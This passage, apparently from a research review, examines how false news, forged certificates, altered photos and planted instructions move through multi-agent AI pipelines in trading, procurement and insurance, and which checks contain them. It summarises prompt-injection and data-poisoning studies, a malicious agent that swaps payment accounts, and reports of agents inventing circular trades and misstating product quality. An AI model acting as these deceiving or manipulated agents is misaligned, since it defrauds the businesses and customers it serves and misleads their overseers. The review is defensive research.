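The star closely resembles the central design in which GPT-4.1 moved to BUY on 24–33% of eligible days when the attacker could only tamper with web content. The definitions of success differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The results may also differ because the star has one agent write the summary and another trade on it, whereas in the central design the agent that combines the reports also makes the decision. In the star, the false story still appeared in some intermediate agent's output in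 every run, but the trader declined to act on a summary full of reservations. If this separation explains the difference, a team benefits from having a separate agent decide whether the evidence is strong enough to trade on.

The debate result is harder to reconcile with the success of the optimist and pessimist. In the failed debate, all three analysts were free to change their minds, and after two rounds the trader saw a false consensus around the fabricated story. The optimist and pessimist have fixed roles, so a false story can't make them agree.

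The experiments also differ on how much ordinary news dilutes the effect of false items. Wang and Saxena found that one especially effective false item still changed every decision after they added 240 ordinary headlines. In the larger pipeline, false articles made up most of the news but changed fewer than a third of decisions. The ordinary headlines were general market commentary, so none contradicted the false claim about the company, and they went to a single agent, with no other agents reading different sources. Genuine reporting on the same company would be a better test, which the researchers leave for future work.

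Screening incoming text for hidden instructions won't solve this problem, because a false report looks like the text a trading agent is supposed to act on. Against the single agent, false information changed 62% of decisions, while planted instructions changed only 14%. Using a stronger model didn't help much either. On the five most effective attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled "adversarial" but acted on 46% of them when they appeared as ordinary headlines, so a laboratory test that labels its own attacks can make a model look much safer than it would be in use. These models are all older than the leading systems of autumn 2026, which may respond differently.

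### Why changed decisions don't measure money lost

An attack can change a trading system's decision without changing its portfolio. If the system already holds as many of a company's shares as it can afford, a false signal to buy doesn't lead to a trade. If a false report does lead to a trade, the victim still makes money when the price happens to move in the trade's favor.

Na and colleagues measured this by taking a simulated portfolio of $100,000, changing one day's decision to the attacked one and recalculating the final value:

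| Attack | Decisions moved | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's instructions | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager's input | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader's objective | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager changed twice as many decisions as the attack on the researcher but caused a smaller average loss. False news produced a tiny profit. Reversing the trader's objective usually lost money when it succeeded, but a few lucky days made the average positive. No average gain or loss exceeds 0.06% of the portfolio, although each average is the effect of a single changed decision and excludes trading costs.

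A sustained campaign of false news pushing towards BUY did more damage. Without an attack, the voting design finished 12.3 percentage points ahead of an investor who bought and held the assets. Under the campaign, its lead shrank to 0.3 points, while the central design's lead shrank only from 5.4 to 1.4 points. Na and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger performance without an attack doesn't guarantee financial robustness.

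The voting system probably lost its lead simply because the attack made it buy in a falling market. Before the attack, it had almost always chosen to hold, so it must have spent much of the quarter in cash. It could then finish 12 points ahead of an investor who buys and holds only if the assets fell. Pushing it into buying made its position more like that investor's. In a rising market, the same attack could have improved its return.

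In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, false market signals changed the trades of a single agent that started with $10,000 and traded six shares. A campaign of false bullish signals left the agent $1,309 better off on average, though one share accounted for most of that gain and the account went through deeper losses along the way. A bearish campaign cost the agent $309. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but whether the agent gained or lost depended on the market. The bullish campaign may have served the attacker's purpose even though the agent profited, since each false signal led it to take a position of about $16,000. If enough agents read the same feed, their orders could move the price, but the simulation doesn't measure this.

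The same problem appears in an experiment with a single agent trading Bitcoin. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added false versions of real news every day for 60 days in March and April 2023, and used the agent's reactions to improve later attacks. The strongest attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%), but the agent's return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%, so the agent's financial loss is a poor measure of how much an attack influenced its decisions.

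Besides publishing false news, this attack altered the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without the altered instructions, it changed 14 decisions. The researchers then gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of similar periods in the past, so it could judge whether a story fitted the market. With the summary, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16. But the share of false items among the news the agent retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%, so the agent may have resisted false news better or just read less of it. A difference of five decisions in a single run is also too small to be conclusive.

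Changing fewer inputs can sometimes cause larger losses. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation. They targeted a single trading system that combines a conventional price forecast with a language model's reading of the news, so no error passed between agents. The altered headlines would have looked normal to a human reader, but they made the model miss which company a story was about or mistake good news for bad. In the worst case, the system's annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points, but the average damage was much smaller, a reduction of about 3–3.5% in cumulative returns. Because the system still made a profit, its owner would probably not have noticed the damage.

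### Losses by live trading agents

In March 2025, fraudulent prompts allegedly led AIXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, to transfer 55.5 ether to an attacker. Na and colleagues cite the case as Incident 1003 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, put the loss at about $100,000 and reported that the attacker had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard.

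Na and colleagues also cite a report by Cointelegraph, another cryptocurrency news site, about an OpenAI employee's agent that accidentally sent $442,000 to someone begging for money online. They attribute this loss to an unguarded action, not an attack. A transfer limit enforced outside the model might have stopped either payment.

The two reports show that an agent with access to a wallet can lose a large sum in one irreversible step. But each case involved a single agent, and neither loss began with false market news. In the first, the attacker reached the agent through its control panel. The evidence that false news can pass through several agents and cause a bad trade still comes from simulations.

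## How does a false supplier or claimant document reach a payment?

Few published experiments test procurement or claims from end to end, and none seems to follow a forged certificate or an altered photograph through several agents to a payment. Most of the evidence covers single steps, such as reading a supplier's file, choosing a supplier or paying an account. It shows where a false document could get through, but not how often one would reach a payment. Some newer benchmarks simulate whole markets. *BazaarBench* (2026), for example, checks agents' claims against recorded ownership, item condition and earlier commitments, but its trades are between consumers.

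### How one certificate changes an award

Suppose a buyer scores suppliers out of 100 on price, delivery and compliance and combines the scores like this:

total = 0.5 × price + 0.2 × delivery + 0.3 × compliance

| | Price | Delivery | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 70 | 80 | 90 | 78 |
| Supplier B, true record | 90 | 75 | 40 | 72 |
| Supplier B, with a false certificate | 90 | 75 | 90 | 87 |

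Supplier B is cheaper than Supplier A but has no valid safety certificate, so A should win by six points. B uploads a false certificate and the compliance agent accepts it, which raises B's compliance score by 50 points. The scoring agent correctly adds 15 points to B's total as a result, and B wins by nine.

B can beat A with a compliance score below 90. Its price and delivery scores already contribute 60 points, and compliance has a weight of 0.3, so any compliance score above 60 takes B's total past A's 78. Even if the compliance agent doubted the certificate and gave B only 65, B would still win the contract by 79.5 to 78.

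The person who approves the award sees only the totals, 87 for B and 78 for A. B's nine-point lead looks more comfortable than A's true lead of six points, and the approver can't tell from the totals that the result depends on one certificate.

A minimum compliance score of 50 would exclude B on its true record, but with the false certificate B would meet the minimum too. The minimum stops a low price from outweighing a compliance problem only if the problem is known.

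The weights also show which document most deserves a check. If B falsified either its price or its delivery score to get a perfect 100, its total would reach only 77. Compliance is the only single score that B could falsify to win this contract. A program could run the same calculation before every award and show the approver which score the result depends on.

### Whether an agent compares the claim with other records

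The compliance agent could catch the false certificate by checking other records. *DRNoise* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks, tests whether agents do this when a false document offers an easy answer. One task asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. The answer is Brindle Components, though no true document states this directly. An agent can work it out from the vendor directory, the certificates' expiry dates and the shipping records, and can reach the same answer from a second set of records.

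The researchers then add one short trade-publication review that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, and leave all the true records in place. The review contains no instructions to the agent, so this is a test of falsified data.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched from the right answer to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
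| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only the tasks that the model solved without the false document. A single false page lowered the accuracy of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and look at fewer records, and some had already retrieved the evidence that refuted it. Telling agents to verify their answers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

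The researchers also show mathematically how an agent that is good at the task can fail like this. Suppose it takes *m* lookups to refute a false claim, and before each one the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the claim. Even if it would always answer correctly after the last lookup, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

Checking a certificate might well take three lookups, for example to identify the supplier, find its entry in the issuer's register and compare the dates. If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each lookup, the chance that it stops before completing all three is about 49%.

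The benchmark makes an agent unusually likely to accept the false answer, because only the false document answers the question directly. An agent would be more likely to answer correctly if a register plainly listed the certificate as expired. The tests also used a single agent. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points in a different research framework, so the way the software organises the search probably matters too.

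### Instructions hidden in compliance documents

A supplier can also plant an instruction in the paperwork. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested this on six kinds of industrial document in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. In the procurement task, a model reads a supplier's response to a request for quotation and enters the compliance data in a form. The planted instructions were to ignore part of the model's task, leave out information, replace a true value with a false one, break the required format or leak confidential data.

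Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded, and the rate for procurement was 62.8%. These averages depend mostly on the choice of models. Attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and only 10.7% against Claude Sonnet (the paper names both version 4.6 and version 5). The stated design, with three versions of each attack, would also give 4,500 trials rather than 3,000, so it is unclear exactly what the researchers ran.

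Instructions to falsify a value worked best. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o, in 45% of trials against Claude, and in 74% of procurement trials across all the models. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary correction from a user, which seems plausible. The experiment doesn't test their conclusion that language models are particularly susceptible to misinformation, because a forged certificate contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

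Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions were hidden in the document (57.0%) than when they were added to the end of the prompt (73.2%). The lower figure is more relevant to an attack by a supplier, who controls the file but can't write in the buyer's prompt unless an orchestrator copies text from the file into it.

The scoring method may exaggerate some of these rates. A program searched each output for signs of the attack, such as the planted text. In one procurement run, Claude reported an attempt to change a price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040. A program that searches for the false price might count a warning like this as a successful attack, because the warning quotes that price.

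Claude put that warning in a field for compliance flags. If the scoring agent reads only the price and the compliance score, it won't pass the warning on.

### Businesses that manipulate buying agents

Manipulation can begin before a supplier submits any documents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The paper compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones, which used one tactic each: fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, a weaker planted instruction and a stronger one.

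The results are the average number of payments that went to the manipulative business, out of a maximum of 3.0. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was usually below 1.0, although Gemini's rose to 1.6 for restaurants when the business used the stronger planted instruction. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, planted instructions often diverted every payment. Fake credentials, the tactic closest to a false certificate, also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. These counts include customers that the business might have won honestly, so a tactic's effect is the increase over the count when the business described itself honestly.

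All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, choosing the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A pipeline that waits for every quote before scoring them avoids this bias. But if the agent that talks to suppliers can also place orders, a supplier that replies within seconds might win the order before the compliance agent has checked anything.

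The agents made worse choices when they had more businesses to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, and by much more with some other models. Bansal and colleagues think the agents started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

### How newer models deal with fraudulent suppliers

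No study appears to have directly repeated the Magentic manipulation tests on current models. The closest newer evidence is from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Each model started with ¥100,000 and could buy from 576 suppliers, of which 152 (26%) were fraudulent. Some of these inflated their prices, while others delivered defective goods or too few. A single agent ran the business, and fixed rules determined the suppliers' prices and decisions.

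| Model | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Average assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥259,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (high reasoning) | 1.99% | ¥301,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥805,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (maximum reasoning) | 19.68% | ¥115,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥1,100 |

Every model paid some fraudulent suppliers. The worst models did only slightly better than a buyer that spread its money evenly across the supplier list, which would send about 26% of it to fraudulent suppliers. All the models contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to their share of the list. They differed in how often they then ordered from them, from 4.0% of contacts for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

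GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money even though it sent almost a fifth of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. A company that judged purchasing agents by profit would have ranked it first.

Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers. Suppliers that cheated after the sale wrote like honest ones, so the agent could detect them only from the goods. But the agents learned little from those goods. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. The agent received no message identifying the supplier of a bad batch, though it could use a tool to trace returned goods. A company that assigns returns to one agent and purchasing to another could easily have the same problem, unless the purchasing agent receives the returns agent's findings.

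The ranking of individual models is unreliable. For 15 of the 18 models, the share paid to fraudulent suppliers varied between runs by more than its average, which might explain why GLM 5.2 did ten times worse with more reasoning. The benchmark also comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, and several Qwen models are in the ranking.

### When the seller's agent makes the false claim

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the sellers' agents decide whether to lie, whereas the researchers in the experiments above wrote the deception themselves. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. In each round, a seller privately chose the quality of its product and then chose what quality to advertise. When customer ratings were the only check on sellers, their agents misrepresented quality without being told to.

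They did this less when sellers could back their claims with a deposit, which a seller loses if a buyer challenges a claim and it turns out to be false. The seller's profit on each item is

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any deposit lost

At a given price, a seller gains from lying about a claim backed by a deposit only if the lie saves more than the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. For example, if an uncertified pump costs $80 less to make and buyers successfully challenge half of all false claims, the deposit has to exceed $160 to make lying unprofitable. In the simulation, buyers learn the true quality after every purchase. A real buyer might not discover a false safety certificate until the pump fails, so the chance of losing the deposit could be much lower.

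Agents can also create false impressions with genuine documents. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which goods or money circulate between companies, to inflate revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part when it was the other party. If it had agreed, the orders, invoices and payments could all have matched, so a program that compares them might have found nothing wrong.

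### Costs a negotiating agent can't see

A supplier can also justify a high price by claiming that its costs, such as steel, have risen. The buyer's agent usually can't see those costs. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, the agents see a public reference price but not the lowest price the supplier would accept. Their score measures how far the price they pay is below the reference price, from 0 at the reference price to 1 at the supplier's minimum. Accepting the supplier's opening offer scores about 0.50, and the models averaged between 0.596 and 0.811.

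If the reference price were $600 and the supplier's minimum were $400, the weakest negotiator would pay about $481 and the best about $438. Neither would know how much lower the supplier would have gone. Fraudulent suppliers that inflate their prices stay within the range that honest suppliers charge, so the price alone doesn't reveal the fraud.

Only 73 of the agents' 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, although this excludes negotiations that the agent abandoned. A buyer that nearly always agrees has little protection against exaggerated claims about costs.

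In the 9,840 negotiations run by Liang and Xu, the buyer had information about demand for the product that was hidden from the seller. The study didn't test the reverse case, so it can't show whether a buying agent accepts a false statement about the seller's costs.

It does show how often agents accept a contract that loses money for one of the parties. The weakest group of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. The prompts contained the formulas for calculating profit, so the weak models had what they needed to recognise the bad deals. An ordinary program could do that calculation before the agent is allowed to accept. The strongest models' results suggest that they calculate profit reliably, but they will still get the wrong figure if they rely on a false cost.

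Restricting agents to numerical offers stops a supplier from making written claims, such as one about steel, but whether this protects the buyer depends on the model. In Liang and Xu's tests, the restriction raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini negotiated with itself, but it helped the seller with Google's stronger Gemini models.

### A changed account number

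A company can order the right goods from the right supplier and still pay a thief if someone changes the account number. *ShadowCart* (Mussiba, 2026) shows this in a small demonstration with a mock payment system. An orchestrator passes a shopping request to a search agent, and a checkout agent pays for the product. The search agent is a malicious third-party package that behaves normally for three orders, then replaces the seller's account and the delivery address. The checkout agent becomes a confused deputy and pays the attacker. The user sees five successful orders, but the payment record shows that the payments for two went to the wrong account.

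In this demonstration, Mussiba wrote the search agent to change the fields and gave the payment step no way to check them, so the reported 100% success rate was certain. The mock record also lists a keyboard and a pair of headphones at $999.99 each, the same price as the laptop, and the pipeline doesn't flag those prices either. The demonstration shows that a wrong account number can pass between agents without an error message, but not how often this happens in real systems.

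Mussiba then added two checks, which blocked both payments. One compared the seller's account with a list of known sellers, and the other compared the address with the customer's usual one. A third rule limited which fields each agent could write, but it didn't flag the changed account, probably because the account was part of the search results, which the agent was allowed to write. An attacker who was already on the list of known sellers would get past the account check.

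The City of Baltimore lost money in much the same way, although no AI agents were involved. *Fabricated Entry, Real Payout* (Pandagle, 2025) reports the city inspector general's August 2025 findings. Someone posing as an employee of a real supplier submitted a forged contact form with an email address that didn't belong to the company. The fraudster then asked the city to change the supplier's bank details and provided a fake cheque as evidence. Three employees in accounts payable approved the changes, and none of them called the supplier.

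The city made two payments to the new account, of $803,384.44 and $721,236.60, totaling $1,524,621.04, and recovered the smaller one. The supplier was a regular contractor of the public works department, according to The Banner, and the city planned to pay it again. Comparing the invoice with an order and a delivery record would probably not have helped, because the city apparently owed the supplier money and only the account was wrong.

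The three approvals may have added little, because all the employees relied on paperwork from the same fraudster. The Banner reports that the warning came from the receiving bank, which noticed that the company's name didn't match the name on the account. That comparison used information the fraudster's forms couldn't change.

A city official said that the employees had broken no policies and that the fraudster had submitted all the necessary documents. The inspector general found that accounts payable lacked policies for verifying suppliers and wasn't using controls introduced after earlier investigations. Both can be true, since an employee can follow rules that require only complete paperwork and still pay a fraudster. An AI agent with the same rules would probably approve the change too, and would do it faster.

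### A false photograph in an insurance claim

In an insurance claim, the customer supplies much of the evidence. Allianz's Nemo, for example, uses seven agents to process claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz doesn't mention photographs in its description of Nemo, and there seems to be no public measurement of how often multi-agent claims systems accept altered photographs, so the following example is hypothetical.

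Suppose a customer in Adelaide claims 450 Australian dollars for food spoiled after a storm. The customer's freezer was almost empty, but they submit a photograph altered to show it full of spoiled meat.

| Agent | What it does | What happens to the false photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the work | It passes the photograph on |
| Cyber | Monitors data security | The file is harmless, so it raises no alarm |
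| Coverage | Checks the policy | The policy covers spoiled food, whatever the photograph shows |
| Weather | Looks for a matching storm | It finds one |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud | It may detect the alteration |
| Payout | Sets the amount | It may rely on the quantity of food shown |
| Audit | Summarises the decisions | It reports that the earlier checks found no problem |

The employee who decides on the payment then reads that the policy covers the loss, that a storm occurred and that the fraud agent found nothing suspicious. Only the fraud check involved the photograph, although the three findings look like separate confirmations.

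Because the storm was real, weather records make the false claim more believable. Other outside data could test the parts of the story that weather records can't. The electricity company's records could show that power at that address came back after 40 minutes, too soon for a freezer full of meat to spoil. Shopping receipts could show how much food the customer had bought, and a search of earlier claims could reveal that someone had used the same photograph before.

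Sending potential rejections to experienced claims handlers protects honest customers from a wrong refusal, but it also directs those handlers to claims the system already doubts. A claim with a convincing false photograph would not be among them. Allianz also compares the system's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, which should reveal many errors. But if an employee approves a false claim and nobody discovers the fraud, the system's recommendation will look correct.

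Most of these claims are for 500 Australian dollars or less, so each loss is small. But a large storm brings many genuine claims at once, and every false claim from the same area would pass the weather check. A hundred claims like the one in the example would cost 45,000 Australian dollars.

The fully automated claims in Allianz's German pet insurance carry a similar risk, and no employee reviews them before payment. A forged vet's invoice with the right date and policy number would match the policy. The system might even be less likely to refer it to staff as uncertain than a genuine but crumpled, badly photographed invoice. The vet's records could expose the forgery, but Allianz doesn't say whether the system checks them.

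## Which checks between agents stop an error from spreading?

A firm can't verify every statement its agents exchange, so it has to choose which checks to add and where. A check can make an agent less likely to accept a false claim from another agent, or more likely to drop one it has already accepted. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models these two effects separately and then tests a defence.

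### When an error spreads faster than agents correct it

The model treats a false claim like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Three quantities determine the spread:

- β, the transmission strength, is the chance that one agent's output leads a reader to adopt the claim in a single round.
- δ, the correction rate, is the chance per round that an agent drops a claim it had adopted.
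- ρ(A) measures how connected the network is. A is a table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is a number calculated from it, the spectral radius. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ(A) equals *k*.

If sᵢ is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, its probability in the next round is

sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The first term covers an agent that had adopted the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that hadn't, but adopts it from at least one of the agents *j* that it reads. While few agents have adopted the claim, its spread is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). The error therefore grows when

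βρ(A) > δ

Suppose three purchasing agents share a workspace and each reads the other two, so ρ(A) = 2. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the growth factor is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A 2% chance that any one agent holds the false claim becomes about 3% after one round and 4.5% after two. A check that cut β to 0.04 would lower the factor to 0.98, and the error would slowly fade. With five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so the same check would only lower the factor to 1.06 and the error would still grow.

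The simple threshold does not work for a one-way chain, such as a pipeline that runs straight from quote to order. No message in such a chain returns to an agent that has already handled it, so ρ(A) is zero and the threshold predicts that errors never grow. Yet in the paper's calibration, a chain of five agents reached 92% adoption. The full equation can still describe a chain.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a model that suits such pipelines better. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's output changed for a given change in its input, and combined these effects along the workflow to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly.

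If each of three agents in a simple chain passes on 80% of a distortion, about 51% reaches the end, because the shares multiply. Halving the share that any one agent passes on halves the amount that reaches the end, regardless of the agent's position. The position of a check still matters because an early check misses errors that enter later, and a late one may no longer have access to the original figure.

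### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks (software kits for assembling agents). They planted a false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in an agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% had in the sixth, LangChain. Some of the teams included a reviewer, which made no difference. But developers train models to follow standing instructions, so an ordinary misreading would probably spread less.

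How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a claim planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The paper credits the coordinator with containing the error. But in a team of four, one infected worker is already 25% of the agents, so in many runs the worker itself apparently never adopted the claim.

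The researchers also conclude that late corrections are harder. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before someone intervened, and the count rose from 1.0 to 3.9 as they delayed the intervention. This count would rise with delay in almost any system. A higher count means there is more to repair, but it isn't evidence that repairs fail more often.

In the attack experiments, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. A bare statement of the claim nearly always failed, except in one setting, where it succeeded in 46.7% of runs. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy or a security warning, it reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. These attacks resemble planted instructions more than falsified data. Neither result is strong evidence of how agents would handle a false price in a supplier's quote, because a price is what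 the agent is looking for there.

The fitted correction rates were close to zero, at 0.02 or less in the attack runs. The calibration runs gave similar rates but are less informative, because they tracked a random codeword that no agent had reason to correct. The model fits the attack runs only roughly. Its mean squared error was 0.029, so its estimates of the share of agents infected were typically off by about 17 percentage points.

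### Tracking claims and returning them to the sender

The defence is a layer between the agents that records every claim and its origin. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claim and delivers the rest of the message.

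Most new claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The lightest version of the defence forwards these with a warning label. The middle version verifies those that come from central agents, using a knowledge base and a language model, and the strict version verifies all of them. Xie and colleagues compared these versions with three simpler defences:

| Defence | Final result not infected | Usable and not infected | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
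|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| A safety check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim tracking, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The second column of results is more useful because the check on whole messages and the rules on agent order kept most final results clean mainly by preventing the agents from finishing the task. The token counts leave out failed runs. If a failed run uses about as many tokens as a successful one, the light version needs about 24,000 tokens for each usable result, and the check on whole messages needs about 181,000.

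The light version of the defence prevented infection in 89% of runs on average, which is the basis for the paper's figure of "at least 89%". With LangGraph and a claim presented as company policy, it prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs. Against the security warnings in LangGraph, all three versions prevented infection in 76.7% of runs, so the extra verification did not improve the result there.

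The researchers then removed parts of the strict version to see which ones mattered. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40.0% of runs ended uninfected, and without screening, 14.4% did. Without isolation and rollback, the layer still screened claims but no longer blocked or returned them. Only 3.1% of runs then ended uninfected, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence, and the system used almost five times as many tokens.

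A check must change what the next agent works from, so a warning can help without blocking anything if it contains the right answer. Singh and Pawar's gates, for example, attached the correct figure and removed most of the altered figures.

By the paper's own rule, however, the defence slowed the error without stopping it, because βρ(A) stayed above δ in every defended case. In LangGraph, the fitted transmission strength fell from 0.42 to 0.07 with the light version and 0.04 with the strict one, but the fitted correction rate, which the defence was meant to raise, fell to zero. The implied growth was 7–15% per round, and the runs ended before the error had spread far. These estimates are rough, since too few agents were infected to show much about how often agents recover. Still, a slow error would have much more time to spread in a negotiation that lasts for days.

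The zero correction rate makes sense because the defence prevents transmission by returning a message before the next agent reads it. The experiments hardly tested the separate task of undoing work that later agents have already built on a false claim.

### What each check catches

Most practical checks reduce transmission, and rollback is the main one that raises the correction rate. The model treats all false claims alike, but the checks differ in which ones they can detect. The table lists the checks roughly from simplest to most demanding.

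| Check | Honest mistake | Falsified data | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Catches missing or impossible values | Misses a plausible false value | Leaves less room for stray text, but not for a false value |
| Source and status on each claim | Makes the mistake easier to trace | Shows who vouches for the claim, not whether it is true | Shows that the text came from outside |
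| Re-reading the original | Catches misreadings and lost qualifications | Misses it, since the original is false | Can expose a changed value, but also exposes the checker to the instruction |
| Recomputing in code | Catches wrong arithmetic | Misses it | Catches a changed result, misses a changed input |
| An independent second source | Catches it if the source covers that fact | Catches it, unless the second source is also false | Catches false facts, misses a change to the task |
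| A different model as checker | Catches errors the models don't share | Misses it if both read the same document | Catches it if the second model resists |
| Rollback | Repairs it after detection | Repairs it after detection | Repairs it after detection, if the file is removed |

Only checking against a second source can show that a well-made document is false. A pipeline with all the other checks will still pass on the contents of a forged certificate accurately, without detecting the forgery.

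### Fixed fields preserve whatever goes into them

Fixed fields mostly help by exposing missing information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. In free text, nobody notices that the request omits the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses. In a form, the field is visibly empty, so the agent asks. They suggest fixed fields for insurance too, where a triage agent would pass on a claim number, policy number, date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph.

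In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested whether the format also protects the content. Agents passed on a brief of twelve facts six times, in one of five formats. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format, compared with 61% to 82% with a very small model. The small model kept the most facts when it used ordinary language and was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With a fixed set of fields, the model lost more facts when it first filled them in, but fewer afterwards.

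Zeng then replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chain. The wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format, about as often as the true name did in chains without the replacement. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so no format could have repaired it. Usually, nothing contradicts a false unit price in a quote either.

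A structured message becomes more powerful when a program can test the decision against it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied this with 48 artificial tasks in finance approval, vendor onboarding and IT access. An orchestrator read a request and passed its requirements to two workers and an agent that made the final decision. In two of the designs, the orchestrator turned each requirement into an exact quotation from the request plus a condition that code could check. In one of these, the software also signed the list, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. These are the shares of runs that ended in a decision violating the request, using the small model Qwen3-8B:

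| Handoff | No attack | Requirement altered on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixed fields, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Checkable list | 14.6% | 79.2% |
| Checkable list, signed | 14.6% | 0% |

Fixed fields alone made little difference. The signed, checkable list did much better, but largely by declining to decide. Without an attack, the design with this list reached a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same rate as fixed fields, and declined to act in 39.6%. When an attacker altered the list, it declined almost every time.

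The benefit may not carry over to better models. With gpt-oss-20b and no attack, the signed list led to four bad decisions in 36 tasks, compared with one for plain fixed fields. With gemma-4-12b, the counts were six and three. These differences are small, but they give no reason to expect the signed list to help when nobody is tampering with the messages.

The signature also protects only what the orchestrator wrote. When the researchers added one hostile line before the signing step, bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. All of those decisions used a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The message signing in Paul and Nandy's six-agent test probably has the same weakness.

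Another set of checks before signing blocked all these attacks. But it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, and the researchers had derived its word lists from the same attack templates.

### Where a claim came from and who has checked it

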